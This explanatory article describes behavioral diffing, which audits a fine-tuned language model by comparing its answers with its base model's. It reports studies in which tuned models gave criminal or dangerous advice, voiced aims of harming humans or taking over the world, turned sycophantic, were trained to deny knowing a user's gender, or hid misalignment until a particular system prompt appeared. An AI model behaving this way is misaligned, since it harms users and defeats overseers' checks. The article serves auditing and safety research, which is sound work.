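# Behavioral Diffing of a Fine-Tuned Language Model Against Its Base Model

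## What behavioral diffing is and why auditors compare a tuned model with its base

Behavioral diffing is a way to find out how fine-tuning has changed a language model. An auditor gives the same large set of prompts to the base model and the fine-tuned model, then searches the two sets of answers for systematic differences, including ones that nobody thought to test for. The result is a list of plain statements, for example that the fine-tuned model gives shorter answers or invents more facts, with evidence of how often each one holds.

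The further training is usually fine-tuning, in which a developer continues to train a working model on a smaller dataset, such as legal questions, support conversations or code, so that it does one job better. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under audit, and the tuned model is the model after it. Researchers often reserve "base model" for a model that has only learned to continue text, but the base model in an audit may already be a finished chat assistant that a company then adapts.

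### A narrow dataset with broad effects

The best-known reason to look for changes outside the trained task comes from Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on insecure code and then asked it questions unrelated to programming. According to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), who repeated the experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the tuned model expressed a willingness to harm and kill humans and a goal of taking over the world, although its training data contained nothing of the kind. Betley and colleagues used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset and extends beyond that dataset's subject.

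OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example from a different dataset, in which GPT-4o was fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice. The researchers asked for ten ways to make money quickly. The original GPT-4o began with freelance work and selling valuables. The tuned model began with robbing a bank, then suggested a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Two such answers to the same prompt, one from each model, form a response pair, the basic data for behavioral diffing.

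*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) counts an increase in a tuned model's misaligned behavior only if fine-tuning caused it, the prompts and the content of the answers both lie outside the fine-tuning domain, and the change in behavior is genuine. A coding model that answers a question about dinner with vulnerable code would not meet these conditions, because the content of its answer is still within the fine-tuning domain.

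Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, each with two random seeds, and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The effect also depends on the dataset. They cite Chua and colleagues (2025), who found that the mid-sized model Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42% after training on medical data. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the effect is an avoidable product of overtraining, because in five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping early avoided it entirely and kept at least 90% of the model's skill at the task. But stopping at the right moment requires testing for the effect at each saved stage of training, and customers who fine-tune GPT-4o can't access those stages, so someone still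 has to check how the tuned model behaves.

### What a fixed evaluation leaves out

Developers normally check a fine-tuned model with evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* that such tests detect only what their designers built them to measure. A company that fine-tunes a model on code would test the model's code, and perhaps its refusals of dangerous requests. Neither test includes a harmless question about earning money, so neither would have revealed the bank robbery.

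Even when a test is on the right subject, its results depend heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues reported a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions they picked afterwards because the answers showed interesting behavior, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein note.

Researchers can write the missing tests once they know what to look for. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* includes a benchmark of 3,202 items that scores eight kinds of misaligned behavior separately, and it reports models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment but quite different profiles across the eight. The benchmark covers emergent misalignment, which researchers now know about, but does not test for side effects that no one has described yet.

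Fine-tuning can have odd side effects. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared LLaVA-Next, a model that handles both images and text, with Vicuna-7B, the text model its developers fine-tuned to make its language component. On 1,000 ordinary chat prompts, LLaVA-Next inserted stray words such as "everybody" or "nobody" into its answers more often than Vicuna-7B did, by 8.6 percentage points. Benchmark authors would be unlikely to think of testing for this in advance.

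Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) discusses a more consequential case, the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The paper suggests that comparing the updated model with its predecessor might have flagged the change before release, but it did not run that comparison.

Open-ended comparison, like fixed testing, can miss behavior that the chosen prompts don't trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model fine-tuned first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless behavior. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions. With a coding-related system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), it gave substantially misaligned answers to two of them. An auditor who compared this model with its base only on everyday prompts could easily miss the problem.

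### From two models to a list of checked hypotheses

Behavioral diffing takes two models and one set of prompts and produces a list of hypotheses, which are testable sentences of the form "the tuned model does X more than the base model". It also measures how well each hypothesis holds on new prompts. The first five steps below follow the pipeline of Kempf and colleagues.

1. The auditor chooses the prompts. Kempf and colleagues took 1,000 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, and used a separate 500 as held-out prompts, which serve only for checking.
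2. Both models answer every prompt, which gives one response pair per prompt.
3. A language model reads each response pair and lists the differences in quality or style, noting which answer shows each property more strongly.
4. A clustering program groups similar differences, and a language model condenses each group into one hypothesis. The majority in the group settles the direction, meaning which of the two models the hypothesis says shows the behavior more.
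5. A judge, again a language model, decides for each response pair whether the hypothesis fits and which answer fits it better. The auditor does not tell the judge which answer came from which model. On the held-out prompts this yields the frequency (the share of response pairs in which the behavior appears) and the accuracy (among those pairs, the share in which the predicted model shows it more).
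6. The auditor estimates how many hypotheses chance alone would produce. One way is a null comparison, which runs the whole method on two sets of answers from the same model, so that every reported difference is false.

To test such a pipeline, researchers need a case where they know at least part of the answer, so they use model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known behavior. Kempf and colleagues used a version of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, fine-tuned on risky financial advice to produce emergent misalignment. One hypothesis was that the tuned model gives advice that is "unethical, dangerous, or harmful". It had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 held-out prompts. A much more common difference was length: the tuned model's answers averaged 68 tokens (word fragments), compared with 496 for the base model. A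 third hypothesis, that the tuned model makes up facts, had an accuracy of 71.3% and a frequency of 39.1%.

The most dangerous change on this list was also the rarest, so sorting the hypotheses by frequency would put it last. The 3.4% figure also doesn't show whether those prompts were about money, in which case the model was behaving as trained, or about something unrelated.

Model organisms are imperfect tests of diffing methods. The Google DeepMind interpretability team, in *building and evaluating model diffing agents*, suspects that most of them also differ from their base models in unintended ways, some more conspicuous than the intended difference. That team and Kempf and colleagues each examined a version of Google's small Gemma-2-9b model that had been trained to assume that the user is a woman. Both groups' methods missed this assumption but correctly found that the tuned model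 wrote shorter and plainer answers, which nobody had intended.

### Neighboring methods and the access they need

A developer can also run a fixed benchmark on both models and subtract the scores. This requires the same access as behavioral diffing and works better once the auditor knows what to measure. The two methods work well in sequence. When Kempf and colleagues compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, their pipeline produced the hypothesis that the newer preview used more tables. No one had documented this change, so they could not have known to benchmark it first. They then counted tables directly and found them in 13.9% of the preview's answers, against 0.7% for the stable version.

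An auditor who questions only the tuned model and reports whatever looks wrong needs a prior idea of what normal answers look like. To measure how much access to a second model helps, the Google DeepMind team made small changes to a model's answers, such as 10% more words or a different indentation width in Python code, and had two nearly identical automated auditors look for them. One auditor could question both the original and the altered model, while the other could question only the altered model. The auditor with both models almost always scored higher. In one run with altered indentation, the auditor without the original model reported that the altered model named all its fictional dogs and cats "Barnaby", which may have been just as true of the original. Single-model auditors had often caught earlier, more blatant alterations.

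The base model is a useful reference only as far as the auditor trusts it. If both models flatter users equally, comparing them won't produce a hypothesis about flattery, so auditing a single model is a better way to find that fault.

Auditors can also compare more than the models' answers. Some methods compare logits, the scores that determine the probability of each possible next token. *Diff Mining* (2026) rests on the idea that small shifts in logits can reveal a change that the answers do not show, even on text unrelated to the changed behavior. Other methods compare the models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or activations (the values that a model computes while it processes text). *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences*, for instance, found traces of the fine-tuning data by comparing activations on only the first few tokens of random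 text.

| Method | What the auditor learns | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark on both models | Change in score on chosen questions | Answers from both models |
| Audit of one model | Behavior that looks wrong in itself | Answers from the tuned model |
| Behavioral diffing | Checked hypotheses about what changed | Answers from both models |
| Comparison of logits | Tokens on which the models disagree | Logits or token probabilities from both models |
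| Comparison of internals | Changes in weights or activations | Weights of both models |

A method labeled "black-box" may still need more than a model's text output, so the label alone doesn't determine which row the method belongs in. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applies the label to a technique that amplifies logit differences, although many commercial services return little besides text. Behavioral diffing needs only the text, so an outside auditor can use it on a closed model as long as the developer still offers both the base and tuned versions.

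### Where the term comes from

In software, a diff lists the lines that differ between two versions of a program. A reviewer who trusts the old version reads only the changed lines. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed reviewing a model's safety in the same way, by concentrating on how it differs from one its developer has already deployed. They traced the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team, which studied the internals of neural networks and had formulated it in 2018. Evan Hubinger (2019) published an early description in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, based on conversations with the team's leader. In his account, model diffing would compare models in terms of "high-level concepts and abstractions", so that an overseer could follow how a model changes during training.

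Lindsey and colleagues applied model diffing to fine-tuning because several studies had suggested that a tuned model largely keeps the mechanisms of its base model. This raised the hope that fine-tuning makes only a small set of changes, which would be easier to understand than the whole model. Their method compared activations, and for some time "model diffing" meant work of that kind. *what we learned trying to diff base and chat models and why* still defines it as the study of the mechanistic changes that fine-tuning introduces.

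Methods that compare models only by their answers developed alongside this work under other names. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) used language models to find the traits, or "vibes", that distinguish two models' answers. For Llama-3-70b and GPT-4, these traits were enough to identify which model had written an answer 80% of the time. Kempf and colleagues adapted the procedure in 2026 and called it model diffing. The Google DeepMind team uses the term "behavioural model diffing" to distinguish comparisons that look only at answers.

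Unlike a software diff, which shows every changed line, a behavioral diff covers only the answers that the auditor collected, so it misses any change that the auditor's prompts did not bring out.

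## Choosing prompts and collecting paired responses

Collecting response pairs is the simplest part of behavioral diffing, but it limits what every later step can find. Kempf and colleagues collected one answer from each model to each of 1,000 WildChat prompts and 500 held-out prompts, with a limit of 1,024 new tokens per answer. An auditor who copies this design still has to choose the source of the prompts, the number of answers per prompt, and the settings for both models.

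### What a sample of ordinary user prompts contains

Researchers collected the 1 million conversations in WildChat by offering free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to share the transcripts (*WildChat*, 2024). The prompts are more diverse than those of the other chat collections in the paper's comparison, cover more languages and include a wider variety of toxic requests. Nobody selected them to reveal a particular difference between two models, so they are a sensible default for an open-ended search.

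A random sample from WildChat is still skewed. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports that only 478,498 of the 1,039,785 transcripts are in English, so more than half of a random sample would be in other languages. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, so every prompt would be over two years old. The prompts also come from users of a free public website, who may ask for different things than a company's paying customers do.

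*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in the later months of the larger release, WildChat-4.8M. They came from automated use, which produced large numbers of prompts with identical templates for tasks such as translation. The study kept only conversations from before September 2024. An auditor who samples the later months without removing duplicates could fill much of the prompt set with one task. Near-copies of a prompt could also end up on both sides of the split, so the held-out prompts would no longer be new.

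### One answer to many prompts, or many answers to few

A language model normally chooses each token at random, in proportion to its probabilities, so it answers the same prompt differently each time. An estimate of how often a behavior appears is therefore uncertain for two reasons: the auditor happened to draw these prompts, and the model happened to give these answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) separates the two. For *n* prompts with one answer each, the variance of the average score is

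variance = (B + W) / n

where B is the variance between prompts (some prompts bring out the behavior more than others) and W is the average variance between answers to the same prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data variance and prediction variance. With K answers to each prompt, only W shrinks, and the variance becomes (B + W/K) / n.

Suppose a behavior appears in half of the answers to one prompt in five and never in answers to the other prompts, so its overall rate is 10%. B is then 0.04 and W is 0.05. If the auditor collects one answer to each of 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 0.9 percentage points. With ten answers to each of 100 prompts, the total number of answers is the same but the standard error is about 2.1 points. One answer per prompt is therefore better as long as new prompts are available and cost nothing extra.

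Both models should answer the same prompts for the same reason. A request for an essay makes any model write at length, and this effect largely cancels when the auditor subtracts one model's score from the other's. If the models answered different prompts, differences between the prompts would add to the noise.

Collecting several answers per prompt is useful when good prompts run out. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a pipeline similar to that of Kempf and colleagues and usually collected one answer per prompt. One of their prompt sets had only 817 questions, so they collected between 20 and 100 answers to each. They used all the answers to a given question either to generate hypotheses or to check them, but not both, because answers to the same question are often nearly identical.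 Measuring how often a model shows a behavior on one particular prompt also requires repeated answers.

### Settings that both models must share

If the two models run under different settings, the diff will include differences caused by those settings. Pope and colleagues sampled from both models at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves each model's own probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0, a model always takes the most probable next token, so a behavior that would otherwise appear in one answer out of ten may never appear. The team also used nucleus sampling at 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step. This keeps answers coherent but removes some of the unusual continuations an auditor might want to see. They compressed the weights of both models to 8-bit precision to save memory.

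A limit on answer length can hide a difference between the models even when it is the same for both. Pope and colleagues stopped answers at 112 tokens to save memory and cost. The same limit would have hidden most of the length difference that Kempf and colleagues found in their Qwen audit. It would also have cut anything the base model tends to put at the end of a long answer, such as a warning, so the base model could have appeared to give fewer warnings than it does.

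The system prompt needs the same care. The GPT-4o model in *Conditional misalignment* looked safe on ordinary questions until a coding-related system prompt preceded them. An auditor who knows which system prompt the finished product will use can run the prompt set both with and without it.

Sometimes identical settings are impossible. Pope and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They allowed the tuned model up to 196 extra tokens for reasoning and deleted that part before the comparison. One resulting hypothesis was still that the tuned model exposes its reasoning, with leftover markers of the reasoning section in some answers. Part of that difference may be an artifact of cutting the reasoning short.

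### Different prompts reveal different changes

Pope and colleagues ran their pipeline on three modified models, using three prompt sets for each, so their results show how much the choice of prompts matters. Persona contains 135 groups of 1,000 statements about values and personality, and the model says whether it would make each statement. BOLD contains the openings of 23,679 Wikipedia sentences for the model to complete. TruthfulQA contains 817 questions about common misconceptions. The pipeline proposed one hypothesis for each group of related prompts. It kept a hypothesis if a language model could use it to identify, better than chance, which of the two models had written an unseen answer.

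| Change to the model | Persona (135 hypotheses) | BOLD (50) | TruthfulQA (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

*Hypotheses that passed the check, averaged over three runs, from Pope and colleagues.*

The last row concerns a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. An auditor using only the Persona prompts would have found no side effects, even though Persona contains 135,000 statements. The BOLD prompts led to hypotheses that the tuned model more often left sentences unfinished, gave vague completions or got facts wrong, none of which mentioned Harry Potter. The effect was mild, since even the best hypothesis separated the two models only modestly better than guessing.

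Different prompts revealed different changes in the edited model, a version of Llama-3-8B. One of the ten edits made Tirana, the capital of Albania, the answer to a question about where a man had lived when he died. On BOLD prompts about entertainers, the edited model often described them as political figures with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. In one run, 15 BOLD hypotheses supported this drift into Eastern European politics, compared with four from Persona. The Persona prompts mostly revealed another behavior, in which the edited model turned a statement into a psychological questionnaire with rating scales.

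Training on another model's reasoning changed behavior on all three prompt sets, which supports Pope and colleagues' view that the choice of prompts matters less when a change is broad. To measure how much the subject of the prompts matters for narrow changes, they instructed a Gemini model to answer as a particular kind of person and then questioned it about 35 other subjects. On average, prompts on 65% of these subjects led to a hypothesis that named the hidden trait. The share was 86% for a Hindu believer but 46% for a supporter of gun rights, because that trait appeared only when the prompts touched on related questions. A more varied prompt set would help in such cases.

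Opposition to LGBTQ rights appeared on only 10% of subjects, which Pope and colleagues attribute to the model's reluctance to take on the role. They doubt that any choice of prompts would help much with a trait the model barely expresses. These traits came from an instruction, though, and a model might more consistently express a trait it learned in fine-tuning.

### The chance of missing a rare behavior

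Even well-chosen prompts can miss a rare behavior. If a behavior appears in each answer with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it in none of *n* answers is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. An auditor who finds no case in 1,000 answers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%.

A behavior that occurs once in 10,000 answers has about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 answers. The auditor would need about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A single case is usually not enough, because the pipeline of Kempf and colleagues builds hypotheses from groups of similar differences. If a group needed five members, a behavior would have to occur in about 0.9% of answers to have a 95% chance of forming a group from 1,000 prompts.

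These figures assume that every prompt is equally likely to trigger the behavior, which is rarely true. If many prompts are drawn at random and each is answered once, the bound still holds for the average rate across prompts of that kind, but the rate on a particular subject could be much higher. A behavior could average one in 10,000 over everyday conversation and still appear in every answer about vaccines.

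Sampling many answers to a few prompts is especially risky when a behavior's rate varies across prompts. Suppose a behavior appears in half of the answers to 1% of prompts and nowhere else. Sampling one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would give a more than 99% chance of seeing it at least once. Sampling a hundred answers to each of ten prompts would give only about a 10% chance, because the ten prompts would probably not include one that triggers it.

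### A trained behavior that ordinary prompts did not reveal

The clearest example of a prompt set failing to bring out a known behavior involves a version of Gemma-2-9b that assumes its user is a woman. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained it on 500 first-person questions, on subjects such as health and lifestyle, with answers that fit a female user, and also trained it to deny knowing the user's gender. They mixed in ten times as many unrelated chat examples so that the small dataset would not leave artificially obvious traces in the model's activations.

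The training worked. Cywiński and colleagues tested the model on two-choice, first-person questions whose correct answer depended on the user's gender. The base model scored at or near chance, and the tuned model did about as well as a base model with the user's gender in its prompt. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the behavior on questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" Yet their pipeline reported nothing about gender on the WildChat prompts.

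Kempf and colleagues considered whether the pipeline had missed the behavior in the answers or the prompts had not brought it out. To find out, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate each of the 1,000 prompts from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to reveal an assumption about gender. A high rating meant that the prompt left the user's gender open and that the answer could change noticeably if the user were a woman. Only 57 prompts scored 4 or higher.

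They then collected 200 answers from each model to each of the 57 prompts, and a judge decided whether each answer assumed a female user. Fewer than 7% of each model's answers did. The base model's rate was slightly higher overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. At these rates, collecting one answer per prompt would yield about four such cases at most from each model, leaving the pipeline almost nothing to find.

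Because 57 prompts is a small sample, Kempf and colleagues rated 19,855 WildChat prompts and repeated the test on the 513 that scored 5. They again found no significant difference, which supports the second explanation, that the behavior hardly appears on WildChat prompts.

One of their examples suggests why even the selected prompts did so poorly. A user asked for a travel guide article on staying safe in Morocco, and the tuned model assumed it was addressing a woman in 30% of its answers, for instance by beginning advice with "As a woman". But the article is for the guide's readers, so the gender of the person requesting it hardly matters. Cywiński and colleagues had trained the model on questions that people ask about themselves, and a rater looking for any prompt where gender might matter could easily include many prompts of other kinds.

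The judge's classifications added noise too. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is also the pipeline's judge, classified one answer as assuming a female user and another as neutral, though both advised modest dress "especially for women". When a behavior is this rare, a few such mistakes can outweigh a real difference.

### General prompts and curated ones

Kempf and colleagues conclude that a prompt set aimed at gender assumptions might still let behavioral diffing find them. The wedding question shows how much more sensitive a well-aimed prompt can be. But an auditor would write such questions only after suspecting that the model makes assumptions about gender, so a curated set has the same weakness as fixed evaluations.

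The 513 prompts also show that filtering is a weak way to curate prompts. Kempf and colleagues knew which behavior they were looking for and searched almost 20,000 real prompts for suitable ones, yet the behavior appeared only with questions written for the purpose. Having a language model write the prompts doesn't guarantee success either, since the Google DeepMind team's diffing agent, which writes its own, missed the same behavior. Methods that use activations, or that amplify a rare behavior until it is visible, depend less on prompts but need more access to the models.

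An auditor can also add variety without guessing at a specific fault by using prompt sets that other researchers wrote for other purposes. BOLD, for example, was not designed to find the side effects of making a model forget Harry Potter. Some prompts are also good at exposing changes unrelated to their subject. In the role-playing experiment by Pope and colleagues, statements about wanting a large following revealed 95% of the other hidden traits, and statements against LGBTQ rights revealed 87%, while politically conservative statements revealed only 41%. A set of contentious statements would be a reasonable addition to any audit. A developer who knows the fine-tuning data can add prompts on its subject and on neighboring ones, then sort the results by domain.

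Adding prompt sets costs little by the standards of model development. Pope and colleagues spent about $0.09 per hypothesis on calls to commercial models, or roughly $18 for the 200 hypotheses from all three sets, excluding the cost of running the two models under comparison. The audit should still include the general sample, because how often a behavior appears depends on the prompts. A behavior that appears in 3.4% of answers to WildChat prompts gives some idea of how often users would encounter it, while the same figure on a curated set mostly reflects how the auditor chose the prompts.

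## Turning response pairs into stated differences

A typical audit produces 1,000 or more response pairs, too many for a person to read and compare closely. In most methods, a language model reads some of the answers and proposes hypotheses, and then, in separate calls, a model tests each hypothesis on many more answers. The methods differ mainly in how many pairs the proposing model reads at a time and in how they reduce its proposals to a short list.

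A small invented example makes it easier to see what each step loses. A furniture shop fine-tunes a chat model on its customer-support messages, and an auditor gives the base model and the tuned model the same 12 everyday prompts. Suppose that a careful human reader would find four differences in the 12 response pairs:

| Difference | Tuned model shows it more | Base model shows it more | No difference |
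|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a shorter answer | 8 pairs | 2 pairs | 2 pairs |
| Apologizes to the user | 5 pairs | 0 pairs | 7 pairs |
| Sends the user elsewhere for help | 4 pairs (to customer service) | 3 pairs (to a doctor or lawyer) | 5 pairs |
| Says that mixing bleach and vinegar is safe | 1 pair | 0 pairs | 11 pairs |

*An invented example, not data from any study.*

Mixing bleach and vinegar releases toxic chlorine gas, so the last difference matters most for safety. It occurs in one of the eight pairs where the tuned model's answer is shorter.

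### Proposing from a few texts and checking on many

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, set out the propose-and-check idea for any two collections of text, such as opinions on Twitter from last year and from this year. They define a hypothesis as a function that takes two texts and returns 1 or 0. For the statement "is longer", the function returns 1 if people consider the first text longer than the second. The classification accuracy of a hypothesis *h* is

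CA(h) = average of h(x₁, x₀)

where x₁ is a random text from one collection and x₀ a random text from the other. A hypothesis with a high score would let a reader tell which collection a text came from.

The proposer was GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, so Zhong and colleagues showed it five texts from each collection and had it complete a sentence comparing the two groups. A typical completion made two claims, for example that one group is more positive while the other is ungrammatical. The check handles only one claim at a time, so the team cut each completion off at the first comma or full stop. They also trained a small classifier to tell the collections apart and built some of the prompts only from the texts it sorted most confidently. This makes the main difference easier to spot but leaves out unusual texts. The prompts produced 60 hypotheses for each comparison.

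A second model, the verifier, then estimated the classification accuracy of each hypothesis on 400 random pairs of texts. It judged which text in each pair fitted the hypothesis better, then judged again with the order of the texts swapped. A pair in which neither text fitted better counted as half a success. The system reported the five hypotheses with the highest scores.

In the invented example, an auditor would compare the two answers to each prompt. "Is shorter" then scores (8 + 2 × ½) / 12, or 75%, and "apologizes" scores 71%. "Sends the user elsewhere for help" scores 54%, because the two models do this about equally often. "Gives dangerous advice about chemicals" also scores 54%, because the tuned model does it only once and the base model never does. The proposer might not suggest this last hypothesis, since if its prompt contains five random answers from each model, there is only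 a 42% chance that the bleach answer is among them.

Zhong and colleagues tested the system on 54 text datasets for which people had already described the main difference. Without a verifier or fine-tuning, a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 gave a description close to the human one for only 7% of the datasets. Ranking its proposals with the verifier raised this to 31%. Fine-tuning the proposer for the task raised it to 61%, and a larger version of GPT-3 reached 76%. A verifier can therefore make up for much of a proposer's weakness, as long as the proposals include a good hypothesis.

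In one case the system's description was better than the human one. Several research teams had used a well-known dataset to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the two groups as film review quotes and film plot summaries, which are the two sources the dataset's creators used.

### Adding a goal and a significance threshold

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, let the user state what they want to learn, for example how the side effects of two drugs differ. A later version of GPT-3 reads the goal along with samples of both collections, over several prompts, until it has proposed 60 hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a statement about a single text, such as "mentions feelings of paranoia". If T(h, x) is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that hypothesis *h* is true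 of text *x*, the validity of the hypothesis is

V(h) = average of T(h, x) over collection A − average of T(h, x) over collection B.

A validator model estimates T for each text. The system then runs a t-test, which measures how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference in averages at least as large as the one observed, and drops every hypothesis with a p-value above 0.001. It repeats the process with the collections swapped to find what is more common in collection B. The validator uses the same half of the data that the proposer sampled from, and the researchers kept the other half for their own evaluation.

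A strict threshold is useful when false alarms would cause serious problems, but it removes rare behavior. The bleach answer has a validity of 1/12, or about 0.08. A t-test on 12 answers from each model gives it a p-value of about 0.16, far above the cut-off. Some differences are also hard to capture with statements about a single text. Whether an answer "is short" depends on what the user asked, but it is usually clear which of two answers to the same prompt is shorter.

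The test used pairs of collections that differed in a relevant way, such as subject, and in a more conspicuous but irrelevant way, such as language. The system was correct 12% more often when it had the goal. In an audit, the conspicuous difference is often answer length. A goal such as "find changes that could harm a user" might direct the proposer to the bleach answer instead of length. But a goal, like a curated prompt set, also makes the search less open-ended.

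### VibeCheck: axes of difference in repeated rounds

VibeCheck (Dunlap et al.) applies the propose-and-check idea to response pairs. It states each difference as an axis with a description of both ends, such as tone, from formal (low) to friendly (high). The axis doesn't specify which model is at which end; the later scores determine that.

A round usually begins with 20 random response pairs in batches of five. GPT-4o reads one batch at a time and lists the axes on which the two models' answers differ. Each batch produces five to ten axes, so four batches may give 20 to 40, with many near-duplicates. A clustering program groups the axes by similarity, and GPT-4o removes duplicates and simplifies the wording until about ten remain, favoring those that came up most often. Its instructions rule out vague axes such as "content quality" and axes that combine several ideas.

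Reading several pairs at once helps because some patterns are visible only across answers. For example, an automated auditor described earlier suspected a model of naming every fictional pet "Barnaby", a pattern that five answers about pets might reveal but a single answer would not.

Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, then score a larger set of response pairs on each axis. The score is 1 if model A's answer is higher on the axis, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the answers are equal or the axis does not apply. Each judge scores every pair in both orders, and the score becomes 0 if the judge's choice depends on the order. VibeCheck averages the two judges' scores and rounds the result to −1, 0 or 1.

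An axis has to pass two cut-offs. The first is a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.2, which measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if the judges would agree on half of the pairs by chance, they must agree on at least 60% of them. This cut-off is meant to remove axes that mean different things to different readers.

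An axis also needs a separability score of at least 0.05 in absolute value. This score is the average of the −1, 0 and 1 scores over all pairs, and its sign shows which model is at the high end. If ties count as half, a separability of 0.05 corresponds to a classification accuracy of 52.5%. This cut-off is easy to meet for a common trait but hard for a rare one. The harmful advice in the Qwen audit by Kempf and colleagues had a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%, but its separability was only 0.034, so VibeCheck would have discarded it.

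A logistic regression classifier learns to predict which model wrote which answer, using the remaining axes as inputs. VibeCheck collects the pairs the classifier gets wrong, and GPT-4o proposes axes for them that are not already on the list. The new axes go through the same reduction and scoring. Dunlap and colleagues usually ran three rounds because they found that new axes no longer reduced the error much after three to five.

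They tested the method on 839 unseen conversations in which Llama-3-70b answered the same prompt as either GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. After one round, the ten best axes identified the right model 68.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ten generic axes that GPT-4o wrote without reading any answers did better, at 72.1%. VibeCheck reached 80.3% after three rounds, so its advantage over the generic list comes from the repeated rounds.

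This figure measures how well the axes tell the models apart, so a rare difference barely affects it. Repetition doesn't help much either, because each new round uses only the pairs that the classifier got wrong. In the invented example, the bleach answer is also short, so a classifier that uses length would already attribute it to the tuned model, and the next round would leave it out.

A behavior that appears in 3.4% of pairs has only about a 50% chance of appearing in a random batch of 20, so it might show up in one run and not the next. Dunlap and colleagues list variation between runs as a limitation of VibeCheck.

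The proposing model can also miss a difference that appears in the responses it reads. Dunlap and colleagues compared human-written answers with answers from GPT-3.5 and checked VibeCheck's findings against those of 200 human annotators. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, but it missed that GPT may make up facts and sticks narrowly to the question. The researchers suspect that their proposer, GPT-4o, missed these differences because it may share the faults of the model it was examining. An auditor can reduce this risk by choosing a proposer from a different developer than the audited model's.

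### Extracting differences from one pair at a time

Kempf and colleagues have Gemini 2.5 Flash read every response pair and list the differences. The two answers are labeled Model A and Model B, and each listed difference names one of them, for example "Model A is more verbose".

In the invented example, A is the base model and B is the tuned model. The 12 pairs would produce 23 entries: ten about length, five about apologies, seven about sending the user elsewhere, and one about bleach. The bleach answer stays in the data whatever happens at later steps, which neither sampling method can guarantee.

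Because Gemini reads one pair at a time, though, it will miss a pattern that exists only across pairs, such as the repeated pet name, unless it happens to record the same small detail each time. It also has to pick out what is important in each pair. If it did not recognize the mixture as toxic, it might record only that the tuned model gave a more direct answer, and no later step goes back to the answers to correct this before the hypothesis is formed.

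Next, the method replaces "Model A" and "Model B" with a placeholder and records separately which model each entry refers to. "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" then become the same sentence. Without this step, the two statements might end up in separate groups, and an auditor could get two contradictory hypotheses about length instead of one with a clear majority. All ten entries about length in the example now read alike, although eight refer to the tuned model and two to the base model.

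The placeholder does not help when the extracting model describes the same difference in opposite terms. Suppose that for two of the eight pairs in which the tuned answer is shorter, Gemini wrote that the base model is more detailed. Those two entries would be credited to the base model. If they were grouped with the entries about brevity, they would count against the majority even though they support the same conclusion. VibeCheck avoids this problem because each of its axes describes both ends.

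### Grouping similar differences

An embedding model turns each entry into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar numbers. Kempf and colleagues used llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Because the embedding reflects an entry's wording, entries that describe quite different behavior can have similar embeddings. For example, "tells the user to contact a doctor" is sensible caution when someone asks about chest pain, but the similarly worded "tells the user to contact customer service" is unhelpful when someone asks for a recipe. A grouping method that works on embeddings could easily merge the two, and the rest of the example assumes that it does.

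Long lists of numbers are hard to group because most of them are about equally far apart. Kempf and colleagues shorten the lists in two steps that VibeCheck does not have. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces each list with 128 numbers that keep as much of the overall variation as possible. UMAP then reduces these to 30 while trying to keep each list close to its nearest neighbors.

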